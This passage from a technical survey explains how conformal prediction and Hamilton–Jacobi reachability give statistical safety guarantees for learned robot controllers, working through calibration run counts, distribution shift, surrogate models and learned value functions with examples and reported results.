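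A robot has to stay safe at every step, so the guarantee has to cover whole runs. The steps within a run are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. A team with 99 runs of 50 steps therefore has 99 calibration scores for each step and cannot pool all 4,950 into one calibration set.

One way to cover all the steps is to use the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no more than the sum of their probabilities. To keep the failure probability over 50 steps to at most 5%, the team computes a separate threshold for each step with α = 0.001, which takes at least 999 runs. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) notes that an earlier method also divided the 5% among the state variables. With 12 variables and 50 steps, each of the 600 thresholds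 gets α = 0.05/600, and the minimum rises to 11,999 runs.

The alternative is to give each run a single score, its largest error at any step. If that error stays below the threshold, so do the errors at its other steps. The team then needs only one threshold, with α = 0.05, and 19 runs are enough to set it.

A calculation shows how much the two approaches can differ. Suppose the network forecasts the direction of a person's walk correctly but misjudges the speed by a constant amount during each run, so the position error grows steadily with time. Across runs, the speed error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second. The table gives the radius for 95% coverage of a five-second run with ten steps per second, assuming plenty of calibration data.

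| Method | Radius after 0.1 s | Radius after 5 s | Minimum number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound over 50 steps | 3 cm | 165 cm | 999 |
| Largest error in the run | 98 cm | 98 cm | 19 |
| Largest weighted error in the run | 2 cm | 98 cm | 19 |

The union bound is too conservative here because it adds up failures that occur together. A person who walks much faster than forecast leaves the circle at many steps of the same run, and the bound counts each of those steps as a separate failed run. The plain maximum is too conservative at early steps because the error at the end of the run sets the radius for every step.

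Weighting solves this by dividing each error by the typical error at that step before taking the maximum. The weights must come from runs outside the calibration set. Hashemi and colleagues learn them while training their model, then use the resulting threshold to inflate the model's reachable set.

### What the probability averages over

The 95% applies to the whole procedure of collecting 99 runs, computing the threshold and carrying out one new run. If many teams did this, on average at least 95% of them would see their new run stay below the threshold. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. In practice, a team calibrates once and uses the same threshold for thousands of runs, so its success rate depends on which 99 runs it collected.

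If the runs are independent and the scores have no ties, the coverage varies between calibration sets according to a Beta distribution with parameters m and n + 1 − m. This is because, for each calibration run, the share of all possible runs that score lower is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the m-th smallest of these n shares.

For n = 99 and α = 0.05, the distribution is Beta(95, 5), with mean 0.95 and standard deviation

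√(0.05 × 0.95 / 101) ≈ 0.022

About 44% of calibration sets give a true coverage below 95%. About one in 40 gives a true coverage below 90%, so the failure rate is more than twice the intended rate. With 9,999 runs, the standard deviation of the true coverage falls to 0.002.

A team that wants assurance about its own threshold can choose a higher one. It then sets two probabilities, the coverage and the confidence that its calibration set delivers that coverage. Lindemann and colleagues give a formula that raises the required quantile by √(ln(1/β)/(2n)), where β is the chance that the calibration set falls short of that coverage. For 95% coverage with 99% confidence, this formula requires more than 900 runs. Using the Beta distribution reduces the number to 90, because when the threshold is the largest of n scores, the coverage falls short of 95% with probability 0.95^n, which drops below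 1% at n = 90. The earlier figure of 300 safe runs for a failure rate below 1% comes from the same calculation, since 0.99^300 is just under 0.05.

Even with a very large calibration set, the coverage is an average over situations, like any bound from samples. If a child is present in 4% of runs and the forecast fails in all of them because the child moves too abruptly, the coverage can still be 95%. Choosing a better score cannot rule this out. Lindemann and colleagues note that a guarantee for each individual input is impossible without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs.

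The team can get guarantees for a few large groups by computing a separate threshold for each. For runs with children, it calibrates the threshold using only such runs. At α = 0.05 it needs 19 of these, or about 475 runs in total if it collects runs at random. This works only for groups the team has thought of and can recognise when the robot is in use. Another option is to divide each error by a learned estimate of its likely size, so that the circle grows around a child. That often helps in practice, but the guarantee remains an average over all runs.

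Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, observe that an estimated reachable set can contain nearly all the probability and still miss a thin region far from the rest. If the unsafe states are in that region, the estimate makes the system look safe when it isn't.

Liu and colleagues asked how many independent samples it takes to find the whole set to within a distance r. In the worst case the number grows as

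(e^{LT}/r)^d

where d is the number of state variables, T is the time horizon and L limits how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. Halving r multiplies the number by 2^d, the same growth as when a reachability tool halves the range of every variable. No method that relies on independent samples can avoid this growth. In tests on a simulated robot arm, choosing the starting states deliberately reduced the number of samples but did not remove the dependence on dimension.

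The requirement n ≥ 1/α − 1, by contrast, does not depend on the number of state variables. Conformal prediction can handle large systems because its guarantee is weaker, covering most runs rather than every reachable state.

### When the plan changes the data

Feedback causes no difficulty if a team tests a finished controller in complete closed-loop runs and then uses it unchanged under the same conditions. Each run is then one draw from the same distribution, however complicated its feedback loop. Feedback becomes a problem when the controller uses the threshold computed from those runs, because this can change its behavior and therefore the distribution of later runs.

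Suppose a car's planner keeps a distance q from a pedestrian's forecast position, but q was calibrated on runs from a planner that drove closer. Given more room, a pedestrian who would have waited may now cross. The new encounters differ from those that produced q, so the old and new runs are not exchangeable. Recalibrating with the new planner gives a different q, which changes the planner again.

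Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured the effect in a simulation of vehicles that cross one another's paths and react to each other. A neural network forecasts the positions of the other vehicles, and a planner with a time step of 0.1 seconds steers around the forecasts. Binny and Dixit compared four ways of handling forecast errors:

- The planner ignores them.
- The planner keeps a distance that comes from a single calibration on 1,000 runs, which Binny and Dixit recorded before any planner used a threshold.
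- The planner starts without a threshold, and each round of 250 runs with the current planner supplies an updated one. This continues for four rounds.
- The rounds proceed in the same way, but each one also retrains the forecasting network.

In the two-vehicle tests, one vehicle used the threshold, and the target was to miss at most 15% of positions. In the three-vehicle tests, all three used it, and the target was at most 10%. A position counts as missed when the vehicle is outside the circle around its forecast. A run counts as a success when the vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

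| Method | Vehicles | Positions missed | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors ignored | 2 | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| One calibration | 2 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 2 | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Repeated, with retraining | 2 | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Errors ignored | 3 | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| One calibration | 3 | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 3 | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
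| Repeated, with retraining | 3 | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

With three vehicles, the threshold from a single calibration was too small and missed four times as many positions as the target allowed. With two, it was far larger than necessary and missed almost none. The vehicle then strayed about twice as far from its intended path as with repeated calibration, and sometimes the two vehicles blocked each other. An engineer therefore cannot assume that an outdated threshold is cautious.

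A missed position also does not necessarily lead to a collision. With three vehicles, the single calibration missed 40.4% of positions, but only 2.3% of the runs ended in a collision. Keeping almost any distance from the forecasts was much safer than keeping none.

Repeated calibration has a formal guarantee only if it settles on a threshold for which the planner generates runs that lead to the same threshold again. Binny and Dixit prove that this happens if a change in the threshold always leads to a smaller change in the next one, but they did not show that their vehicles meet this condition. With three vehicles and no retraining, the miss rate was 11.0%, slightly above the target, and the threshold started to move again when they continued past four rounds.

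### Reweighting the calibration runs

If deployment conditions differ from calibration conditions in a known way, a team can give more weight to the calibration runs that resemble deployment. Each run's weight is the probability density of its conditions in deployment divided by their density in calibration.

Suppose the calibration conditions were dim 10% of the time, 10 of the 99 calibration runs took place in dim light, and the robot will spend half its time in dim light. Each dim run then has weight 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each bright run has weight 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The new run is weighted the same way, and its score is set to infinity because its true score is still unknown. The threshold is the smallest score for which the runs scoring at or below it have at least 95% of the total weight. If the new run is dim, it has 4.8% of the weight, so the threshold is the largest of the 99 scores. If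 dim light had been slightly rarer in calibration, there might have been no finite threshold.

The method assumes that the team knows both densities, that the calibration runs cover every condition that occurs in use, and that the distribution of scores under given conditions has not changed. The last assumption may hold for changes in lighting or floor type, but it fails when pedestrians react to a new planner, because they then behave differently on the same street at the same hour.

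### Thresholds for a bounded shift

Robust conformal prediction can be used when the new distribution is unknown, provided that the distribution of scores in use lies within a stated distance of the one in calibration. The simplest such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most τ, a threshold with a coverage of 1 − α + τ in calibration has a coverage of at least 1 − α in use.

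With 99 runs, α = 0.05 and τ = 0.03, the team aims for 98% and takes the 98th score instead of the 95th. For τ = 0.04 it takes the largest score. Once τ reaches α, here 0.05, the shift could account for every failure the team is willing to accept, and no finite threshold exists however many runs it collects. Hashemi and colleagues use such bounds for the gap between a simulator and the real system, with τ specified by the user. The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the user's value for τ, which calibration runs from the simulator alone cannot provide.

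For a planner that changes the behaviour of others, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, derive the size of the shift from the change in the plan. They assume a constant β that limits how far another agent's path can move when the plan changes by one unit. If q_j is the threshold from runs with the current plan π_j, the next plan is safe with a radius of

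r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + β‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖

The new plan depends on the new radius, so both sides contain an unknown. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues resolve this by also limiting how much the plan changes when the radius changes. The two limits multiply to a number κ, and the last term is then at most κ|r_{j+1} − r_j|. When q_j is smaller than the current radius, the smallest safe choice is

r_{j+1} = (q_j + κr_j)/(1 + κ)

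In a test with a drone flying among five others, the first radius was 8 metres, κ was 0.6 and the first threshold was about 1.31 metres. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 ≈ 3.82 metres, and by the fifth update it had shrunk to about 1.02 metres. The process starts with a very cautious plan and relaxes it no faster than the bound allows.

A simulated car and pedestrian provided a harder test. The pedestrian moved away from the car, which was deliberately left out of the forecast. The target coverage for the pedestrian's whole path was 90%, with 1,000 runs for each update. The method met the target throughout while its radius shrank to about 0.78. Thresholds from a single calibration gave a radius of about 0.54, and their coverage fell to almost zero. Recalibrating after every update without the additional margin also gave almost no coverage in the early rounds, but coverage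 recovered later. In the drone test, none of the methods had a collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones' training, since those drones had learned to avoid collisions and reacted little to the change of plan.

The method's weak point is β, because a pedestrian who is undecided between crossing and waiting can respond to a slight change in the car's speed with a completely different path, and then no moderate value of β is valid. The method also needs an initial radius already known to be safe. The proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below one third, so it does not cover the drone test, although the radius did settle there.

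### Updating the threshold during use

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about how the data change. It adjusts the failure probability after every prediction:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − e_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, e_t is 1 if the last score exceeded its threshold (a miss) and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast α_t adjusts. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0095, which raises the threshold. Each correct prediction raises α_t by 0.0005, so it takes 19 of them to offset one miss.

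Adding up the updates over T predictions shows why the long-run average is right:

average of e_t = α + (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γT)

α_t cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. At zero or below, the threshold is infinite and a miss is impossible, so α_t rises. At 1 or above, the predicted set is empty and every prediction is a miss, so α_t falls. The last term therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the people around the robot do.

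This average is poorly suited to safety because it doesn't depend on when the misses occur. Suppose a robot makes ten predictions per second and spends three minutes in an empty corridor. With nobody to mispredict, it makes 1,800 correct predictions, which raise α_t from 0.05 to 0.95 and make the threshold very small. When a person then appears, the robot could miss up to 100 times in a row before the threshold becomes infinite. The overall miss rate would be 5.3%, close to the target, but the robot would have been wrong about the person's position for ten seconds.

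## Inflating the reachable set of a learned model by its measured error

A reachability tool needs equations for the robot and a network small enough to bound. Many learned robots lack both, but their engineers can still carry out runs. The commonest combination of the two methods therefore computes sets for a simplified model and uses real runs to measure how wrong that model is:

1. Fit a simple model to the robot, to its large controller or to the two together.
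2. Compute the model's reachable set at every step.
3. Carry out n further runs of the real system and score each one by how far it departs from the model.
4. Take the conformal threshold q of these scores and enlarge, or inflate, every reachable set by q.

If no inflated set touches the unsafe region, a new run is safe with probability at least 1 − α.

### Ninety-nine runs towards a person

For the robot approaching a person, the tighter analysis gave an interval from l_k to h_k for the gap at each step k, and l_k never fell below 0.60 metres. That analysis assumed disturbances of at most two centimetres per step. Suppose the engineers doubt this limit, and the real policy is a large network that only roughly follows u = 0.5(d − 1). They carry out 99 runs of 30 seconds, start each one at a random gap between 2.0 and 2.4 metres, and score it by the farthest it ever leaves the interval:

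S = max over all k of max(l_k − d_k, d_k − h_k, 0)

A run that always stays inside the interval scores zero. For α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.07 metres, the smallest gap in the inflated intervals is 0.60 − 0.07 = 0.53 metres, so the next run stays at least half a metre from the person with probability at least 95%.

For α = 0.01, the threshold is the largest score. If that score is 0.12 metres, the bound falls to 0.48 metres and the 99% claim fails. But the robot may never have come that close to the person, because the worst run could have left the interval on the far side, or at step 10, when the lower end was still at 1.44 metres. A score that counts only departures towards the person would ignore those on the far side, but engineers who switch to it after seeing the scores need 99 new runs.

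The engineers could also skip the intervals and score each run by its smallest gap. The next run's smallest gap would then be at least the fifth smallest of the 99 gaps, with the same 95% probability. For this question, the direct bound is never worse than the one from the intervals, because a run with score S never comes closer than 0.60 − S metres. But the intervals can also be used for other questions without further runs. If the engineers later want to know whether the robot could back into a cabinet, they can compare the same inflated intervals with the cabinet's position.

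### What the theorem promises

Hashemi and colleagues prove a general version for a model that takes a starting state and predicts the whole run at once. Let M be a set that contains every run the model predicts from the starting set X_0, and let q be the conformal threshold for the largest weighted error in a run. Then

P(the new run lies in M ⊕ B_q) ≥ 1 − α

The set M ⊕ B_q contains every sum of a run in M and an error in B_q. The box B_q allows an error of up to q/a_j in the j-th entry of the run, where a_j is the weight of that entry. Each entry is the value of one state variable at one step.

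With probability at least 1 − α, the difference between the new run and the model's prediction from the same start lies in B_q. The prediction lies in M because the start lies in X_0. The run therefore lies in M ⊕ B_q with probability at least 1 − α.

The theorem does not require an accurate model, since a poor one only makes q large. It does require the following:

- M contains all the model's runs, so the tool that computes it must be sound.
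- The calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, including in where they start. If the robot started uniformly between 2.0 and 2.4 metres in calibration and always starts at 2.0 metres in use, the guarantee no longer applies.
- The engineers fix the model and the weights before they calibrate.
- The new run is no longer than the calibration runs.

The probability refers to one new run from a random start. It is not the probability that the inflated set contains every state the robot can reach.

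### Small networks in place of an image-based controller

When the physics is simple and only the controller is too large to verify, the learned model can be a smaller controller that approximates the original. Geng, Dutta and Ruchkin (2023) tried this in *Bridging Dimensions* on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The original controllers receive a 64-by-64-pixel image and a velocity, which they process with ten or twelve convolutional layers. The replacements receive the state itself and have two layers of 20 neurons.

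The small network is trained to reproduce the large one's actions and to keep its output from changing steeply with its input, because steep networks give loose reachability bounds. One small network rarely imitates the large one well everywhere, so the method divides the starting set into regions. Where the imitation is poor, it splits the region and trains again. POLAR, the predecessor of POLAR-Express, then computes the reachable sets.

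Geng and colleagues compare two ways of measuring the remaining error. The trajectory score is the largest distance between a run with the large controller and a run with the small one from the same start. They use its threshold to enlarge the finished sets. The action score is the largest difference between the two controllers' actions in matching states. They use its threshold to widen the range of possible actions at every step of the set computation.

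The approach example shows why the action score tends to cost more. If the actions differ by up to e metres per second, the gap can change by an extra 0.1e metres per step. Adding this to the disturbance gives a guaranteed minimum gap of

1 − 20(0.02 + 0.1e) = 0.6 − 2e metres

An error of 5 centimetres per second therefore uses up the whole margin. The calculation has to allow for an error that pushes the robot towards the person at every step. Real errors often change sign and partly cancel, and the trajectory score measures only the error that remains.

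In the tests, the pendulum had to be within a narrow range of angles after 30 steps, and the car had to be past a certain point on the hill after 100. For the pendulum, Geng and colleagues calibrated on 60 runs in each of 64 regions, with a target of 95%. They then divided the starting set into 40,000 cells and tried to prove each one safe. A cell counted as truly safe if ten simulated runs from it all succeeded. The baseline applied conformal prediction directly to runs of the large controller.

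| Method | Pendulum: safe cells proved | Pendulum: "safe" verdicts correct | Car: safe cells proved | Car: "safe" verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs only | 65.6% | 100.0% | 46.9% | 99.2% |
| Trajectory error, one small network | 59.1% | 62.9% | 72.2% | 96.2% |
| Trajectory error, four small networks | 79.4% | 99.9% | 72.1% | 97.9% |
| Action error, one small network | 6.0% | 100.0% | 5.0% | 91.7% |
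| Action error, four small networks | 40.5% | 100.0% | 12.6% | 91.3% |

With four small networks and the trajectory score, the method proved more of the safe cells safe than the baseline did on both tasks. This is probably because the baseline relies on 60 runs per region, whereas the model's reachable sets can distinguish neighbouring cells. The 62.9% for a single network on the pendulum may be an error, since the other rates in the paper imply about 87%, but both figures are below the 95% target.

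The action-based method also missed the target on the car. Geng and colleagues suspect this is because errors at different times in a run are not independent. A simpler explanation may be that the guarantee averages over all starting states, not just those in cells declared safe. With four networks, the method declared only about 6% of the car's cells safe, so failures from 5% of the starting states could make most of those verdicts wrong without violating the guarantee.

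Averaging also weakens the verdicts on individual cells for the pendulum. Each calibration region contains 625 cells, so a 95% guarantee for the region allows failure from every state in 31 of them.

The proof supports only a weaker version of the paper's main theorem. Under the theorem as stated, the inflated set contains the large controller's entire reachable set with probability at least 1 − α. The proof considers a single new start drawn at random and establishes the bound only for the run from that start. Another theorem gives a probability of at least (1 − α)^n for n regions together. For 64 regions at 95% each, this lower bound is less than 4%.

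The procedure keeps splitting regions and training new networks until the thresholds are small enough, so the guarantee requires a final calibration on fresh runs. The method also assumes that each state produces exactly one image, so lighting cannot vary unless it is part of the state.

### A surrogate for a noisy robot and an imperfect simulator

Hashemi and colleagues replace the whole closed loop with a surrogate, a neural network that turns the starting state into a complete run. The system it replaces is a simulator, which they run without using its equations. For a quadcopter with 12 state variables and 100 steps, the network produces 1,200 numbers. To make training manageable, it learns only every second step and fills in the others by interpolation.

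Hashemi and colleagues train the surrogate to keep the later inflation small, by minimising the quantile of the scores that will become the threshold. The usual loss, the mean squared error, can leave a few runs with very large errors, and those runs determine the threshold. The training also penalises steepness in the network, for the same reason as with the small controllers.

To reach a probability of 99.99% without any shift, they calibrated on 20,000 runs. The error stayed below the threshold in 99.99% of 300,000 test runs, and all 10,000 runs they compared with the inflated set lay inside it. Their earlier method, which relied on the union bound, would have needed at least 24 million calibration runs. Training took about two hours, and computing the set took less than three minutes.

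In other tests, Hashemi and colleagues made the system in use differ from the simulator by strengthening the random noise. They compared an ordinary threshold with a robust one, which allows for a total variation distance of up to τ. Besides the quadcopter, they used an unstable oscillator with two state variables.

| System | τ | Target | Threshold held: ordinary | Threshold held: robust | Run inside set: ordinary | Run inside set: robust |
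|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 0.15 | 80% | 70.9% | 88.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Quadcopter | 0.25 | 70% | 49.6% | 80.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Oscillator | 0.225 | 77% | 55.7% | 95.9% | 56.5% | 95.9% |

Only the robust threshold met its target, and it did so every time. On the quadcopter, the ordinary threshold's failure had no visible effect because the surrogate's reachable set was loose enough to contain all the test runs anyway. The oscillator started from a square only 0.005 wide, and the tool computed the surrogate's set exactly. With so little slack, 43% of the runs left the inflated set. A team that checks only whether test runs stay inside the set can therefore miss a bad threshold until it switches to a more precise tool.

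Hashemi and colleagues confirmed that their shifts stayed below τ by comparing 300,000 runs of the simulator with 300,000 runs of the changed system, which was also simulated. A team with that many runs of a real robot could calibrate on them and would not need the simulator.

### ReCORS: training a policy to pass the check

Both designs so far verify a finished policy. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) train the policy and the model together so that the final verification is more likely to succeed. Their method, ReCORS, uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to collect more reward.

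The model predicts the next state from the current state and action. Training starts with runs of random actions and then repeats a cycle:

1. Collect runs with the current policy.
2. Update the model on these runs, with extra weight on the state variables that matter most for safety.
3. Update the policy to increase its reward and to keep the predicted states, widened by their expected error, out of the unsafe region.
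4. Extend the horizon by one step if the current one passes the check, or after a fixed number of cycles.

Step 3 requires knowing how the error margin changes with the policy. An ordinary conformal threshold cannot provide this because it is computed by sorting scores, which gives no useful gradient. A small additional network therefore predicts the margin during training. Its predictions carry no guarantee, so after training Ma and colleagues freeze the policy and the model and compute proper conformal thresholds from up to 1,000 new runs.

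The final check takes one starting state at a time. It predicts the run from that state, surrounds each predicted state with a ball whose radius is the threshold for that step, and tests whether any ball touches the unsafe region. If a share v of N random starting states passes, the bound is

P(a run is safe) ≥ (v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) (1 − α)(1 − δ)

The square root allows for chance in the choice of starting states, and δ is the probability that this allowance is too small. Ma and colleagues used N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, which makes the square root about 0.03. Even if every starting state passes, the bound is only 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83, so the policy could still fail in 17% of its runs. Lowering α to 0.01, which 1,000 calibration runs permit, would raise this bound to 0.91 but enlarge the balls.

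The proof assumes that the conformal guarantee holds for each starting state, but split conformal prediction provides it only on average over starts. The bound changes little without this assumption. A run can be unsafe only if its start fails the check or the run leaves its balls, so the probability of an unsafe run is at most the sum of the probabilities of these two failures. If every start passes, the bound is (0.97 − 0.10) × 0.95, which is again about 0.83. If only half of them pass, it is 0.35 instead of 0.40.

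Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five other methods for safe reinforcement learning on seven simulated tasks. On cart-pole, ReCORS kept a high safety bound for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the others had a useful bound after 20 steps. RESPO and CRPO did about as well as ReCORS on drone tasks, but only because their drones had learned to barely move and earned hardly any reward. On HalfCheetah, a running robot with a speed limit, two methods earned more reward than ReCORS but had worse safety bounds.

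All these tasks give the policy the exact state, and Ma and colleagues name this as the main open problem. Their longest guarantees cover only seconds of motion. The ReCORS policies broke very few safety limits in much longer simulated runs, but those tests don't establish a formal bound.

### What a set with most of the probability can miss

Even after inflation, a run can leave the set with probability up to α, and the theorem does not limit how far outside it can go. Liu and colleagues show when a set that contains most of the probability must also be close to every reachable state.

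The approach example shows the idea in one dimension. Suppose a run depends only on its starting gap, which is uniformly distributed between 2.0 and 2.4 metres, and the threshold of 0.07 metres covers exactly 95% of starts. The uncovered starts then have a total length of 0.02 metres, so each is within 0.02 metres of a covered one. If the score changes by at most as much as the starting gap does, no score exceeds 0.07 + 0.02 = 0.09 metres. The gap then never falls below 0.51 metres, and the robot is safe from every start.

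The same reasoning is much weaker in high dimensions. With 12 state variables, 5% of a box's volume can fill a smaller box in one corner with sides 78% as long. A start at the tip of that corner is far from any covered start, so its run could be very different from the covered runs.

Liu and colleagues state general conditions for closed loops without disturbances:

- The starting set has no thin spikes. More precisely, every point of the set belongs to a ball of radius r_0 that fits inside it.
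- Two runs that start close together move apart by at most a factor of e^{LT} over the time horizon T.
- The sampling density is nowhere lower than ρ times the uniform density.

If all three hold, a ball of radius r around any reachable state has a probability of at least

Γ = ρ (r / (2Re^{LT}))^d

where d is the number of state variables and R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. The formula applies for r up to r_0e^{LT}. A set that misses a probability of less than Γ cannot miss such a ball completely, so it comes within r of every reachable state.

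Γ shrinks quickly as the number of variables d grows. With uniform sampling, no separation between runs and a distance r of one tenth of R, Γ is 1/20^d, which is 5% for one variable, 0.25% for two and 1 in 160,000 for four. For four variables, a conformal threshold with such a small α needs about 160,000 calibration runs, or 8.7 million if neighbouring runs move apart by a factor of 2.7. For 12 variables, it needs about 4 × 10^15 runs even without any separation.

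Most benchmarks start from a box, which fails the first condition because no ball inside the box reaches its corners. Liu and colleagues rounded off the corners in their robot-arm test. Failing the condition matters little in practice, because a small ball centred on a corner still has 1/2^d of its volume inside the box, which is enough to derive Γ.

The sampling density matters more. Liu and colleagues sampled starting states from a disc, once uniformly and twice with densities that fell to zero at the edge. The dynamics stretched the disc into an ellipse 5.4 wide and 2 high, and one of their estimators reconstructed the ellipse from a million end points. Its largest error was about 0.007 with uniform sampling, 0.06 with the density that fell more slowly and 0.18 with the one that fell faster. All three distributions can produce every state in the ellipse, but two of them rarely produce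 states near its edge. Runs recorded in normal operation have the same weakness, since they seldom start from unusual states.

In the robot-arm test, targeted sampling meant searching for starting states whose runs end far from those already seen. The slopes that Liu and colleagues measured imply that halving the error requires the following increase in the number of samples:

| State variables | Uniform sampling | Targeted sampling |
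|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 times | 7 times |
| 6 | 27 times | 13 times |
| 8 | 65 times | 23 times |

These figures are for sets built from samples alone. An inflated set has an advantage because the model's reachable set already covers rare starting states that no run has sampled. It can miss a distant region only where the model is wrong by more than q, for instance if an image-based controller reacts badly to a few views that its small replacement never receives. The exponential factor e^{LT} is also a worst case. In the approach example, runs from different starts converge, so an initial error shrinks by 5% at every step.

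## Learned safety value functions and their correction from samples

Forward reachability tracks the robot under one fixed controller from its possible starting states. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards from failure to find every state from which no control is guaranteed to avoid failure. It considers all possible controls, so it also yields the best control for staying safe. Engineers can use that control to protect any policy, including one too large to verify.

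### The value of a state

The analysis needs a safety margin l(x), which is positive when the robot is safe and zero or negative when it has failed. For the robot approaching a person, l is d − 0.5, the gap in metres minus the half-metre limit. So far the robot could change its speed at once. Suppose instead that its speed v towards the person is a second state variable, that it can accelerate or brake at up to 1.5 metres per second squared, and that wheel slip can change this by up to 0.5:

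rate of change of d = −v

rate of change of v = u + w, with |u| ≤ 1.5 and |w| ≤ 0.5

The value function V(x,t) is the smallest margin between time t and the horizon T, under the best control and the worst disturbance:

V(x,t) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the smallest l(x(s)) for t ≤ s ≤ T

The best control here is full braking. The worst slip reduces the braking to 1 metre per second squared, so the robot needs v²/2 metres to stop. If the horizon leaves enough time for that,

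V = d − v²/2 − 0.5 when the robot drives forward, and V = d − 0.5 otherwise.

Where the safety value function V is positive, some control keeps the robot safe against every permitted disturbance. The states where V is zero or negative form the backward reachable tube, from which no control can guarantee safety. For example, a robot that is 0.9 metres away and moving at 1 metre per second still has a margin of 0.4 metres, but V is −0.1, so it may not be able to stop in time.

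Few systems have such a simple formula for V. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give the variational inequality that V satisfies in general:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x,T) = l(x)

H = max over u, min over w, of ∇V · f(x,u,w)

H is the rate at which the robot's motion changes V, again under the best control and the worst disturbance. Neither term can be negative, and at least one must be zero. If the worst moment is still ahead, the first term is zero and V stays constant along the run. If the worst moment is now, V equals the current margin. In the example, V does not depend on time and its gradient is (1, −v) when the robot drives forward, so H = −v + 1.5v − 0.5v = 0, as required.

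V also provides a safety filter, which checks each action the policy proposes. The filter allows an action if V would still be positive afterwards. Otherwise it applies the control that maximises H, which in the example is full braking. At 1 metre per second the filter overrides the policy at a gap of about 1 metre, and at 2 metres per second at about 2.5 metres.

### From a grid to a neural network

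The standard way to solve the inequality is to compute V at every point of a grid. With 100 points per state variable, two variables need 10^4 points and six need 10^12, or 4 terabytes at four bytes per point. Lin and colleagues solved a three-variable problem with about a million points in at most two seconds on a graphics processor, but grids become impractical beyond about five variables.

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) replaced the grid with a neural network that computes an estimate Ṽ of the value from a state and a time. Training penalises the network wherever its output violates the variational inequality, so it needs no solved examples. The amount of computation depends on the tube's complexity, not directly on the number of variables. Bansal and Tomlin used the method for a collision problem with nine variables and a narrow-passage problem with ten.

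The network's errors invalidate the proof. In the example, the true value at a gap of 0.95 metres and a speed of 1 metre per second is −0.05. If the network overestimates it by 0.1, the filter treats the state as safe, and in the worst case the robot stops 5 centimetres inside the limit. A small average training error does not rule out an error of this size at a particular state.

### Finding a level that separates safe from unsafe

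Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, repaired the learned function by testing it against its own control. Ṽ yields a control in the same way as V does, and a simulator can run it from any state. If the simulated run stays safe, the state is safe, because the best control can do no worse. The repair looks for a level δ such that states with Ṽ above δ almost never lead to failure:

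1. Start with δ so low that it excludes no state.
2. Draw N states at random from those with Ṽ above δ.
3. Simulate a run from each one under the learned control.
4. If any run fails, raise δ to the highest learned value among the failed starting states and return to step 2. If none fails, stop.

Let S be the set of states above the final level. If

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

then, with probability at least 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of S is unsafe. Lin and Bansal chose ε = 0.001 and β = 10^−16, which requires 75,683 runs per round. The procedure usually took three or four rounds. High confidence is cheap because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, but halving ε doubles the number of runs.

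The correction was almost zero for a car with three state variables that had to avoid a circle. It removed 26% of the learned safe set for three cars, with nine variables in total, that had to avoid one another. About five of a million new samples failed, compared with the thousand allowed by the bound.

Lin and Bansal also tested a deliberately undertrained network for the single car. The correction rose to 0.37 metres, more than the obstacle's radius of 0.25 metres. Most errors occurred at headings near 180 degrees, but the method raised the level at every heading. When they sorted the states into ten groups by predicted error and corrected each group separately, the safe set grew by 35%.

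### Accepting a few failures

A single failed run can push δ up and remove a large region that is almost entirely safe. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore fix a level, simulate N runs from the states above it and count the failures k. The bound ε is the smallest number for which

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(N,i) ε^i (1−ε)^{N−i} ≤ β

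The left-hand side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true failure rate were ε. When it is below β, the true rate is below ε with confidence 1 − β. For the three cars, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, a rate of 0.020%. With 90% confidence, the true rate is below 0.021%.

Choosing a level is therefore a trade-off between the probability of safety and the verified volume. With β again at 10^−16, accepting 99.974% safety instead of 99.999% raised the verified volume for the three cars from 0.56 to 0.81. Engineers who compare a thousand levels and keep the best one have to multiply β by a thousand, but the resulting 10^−13 is still negligible.

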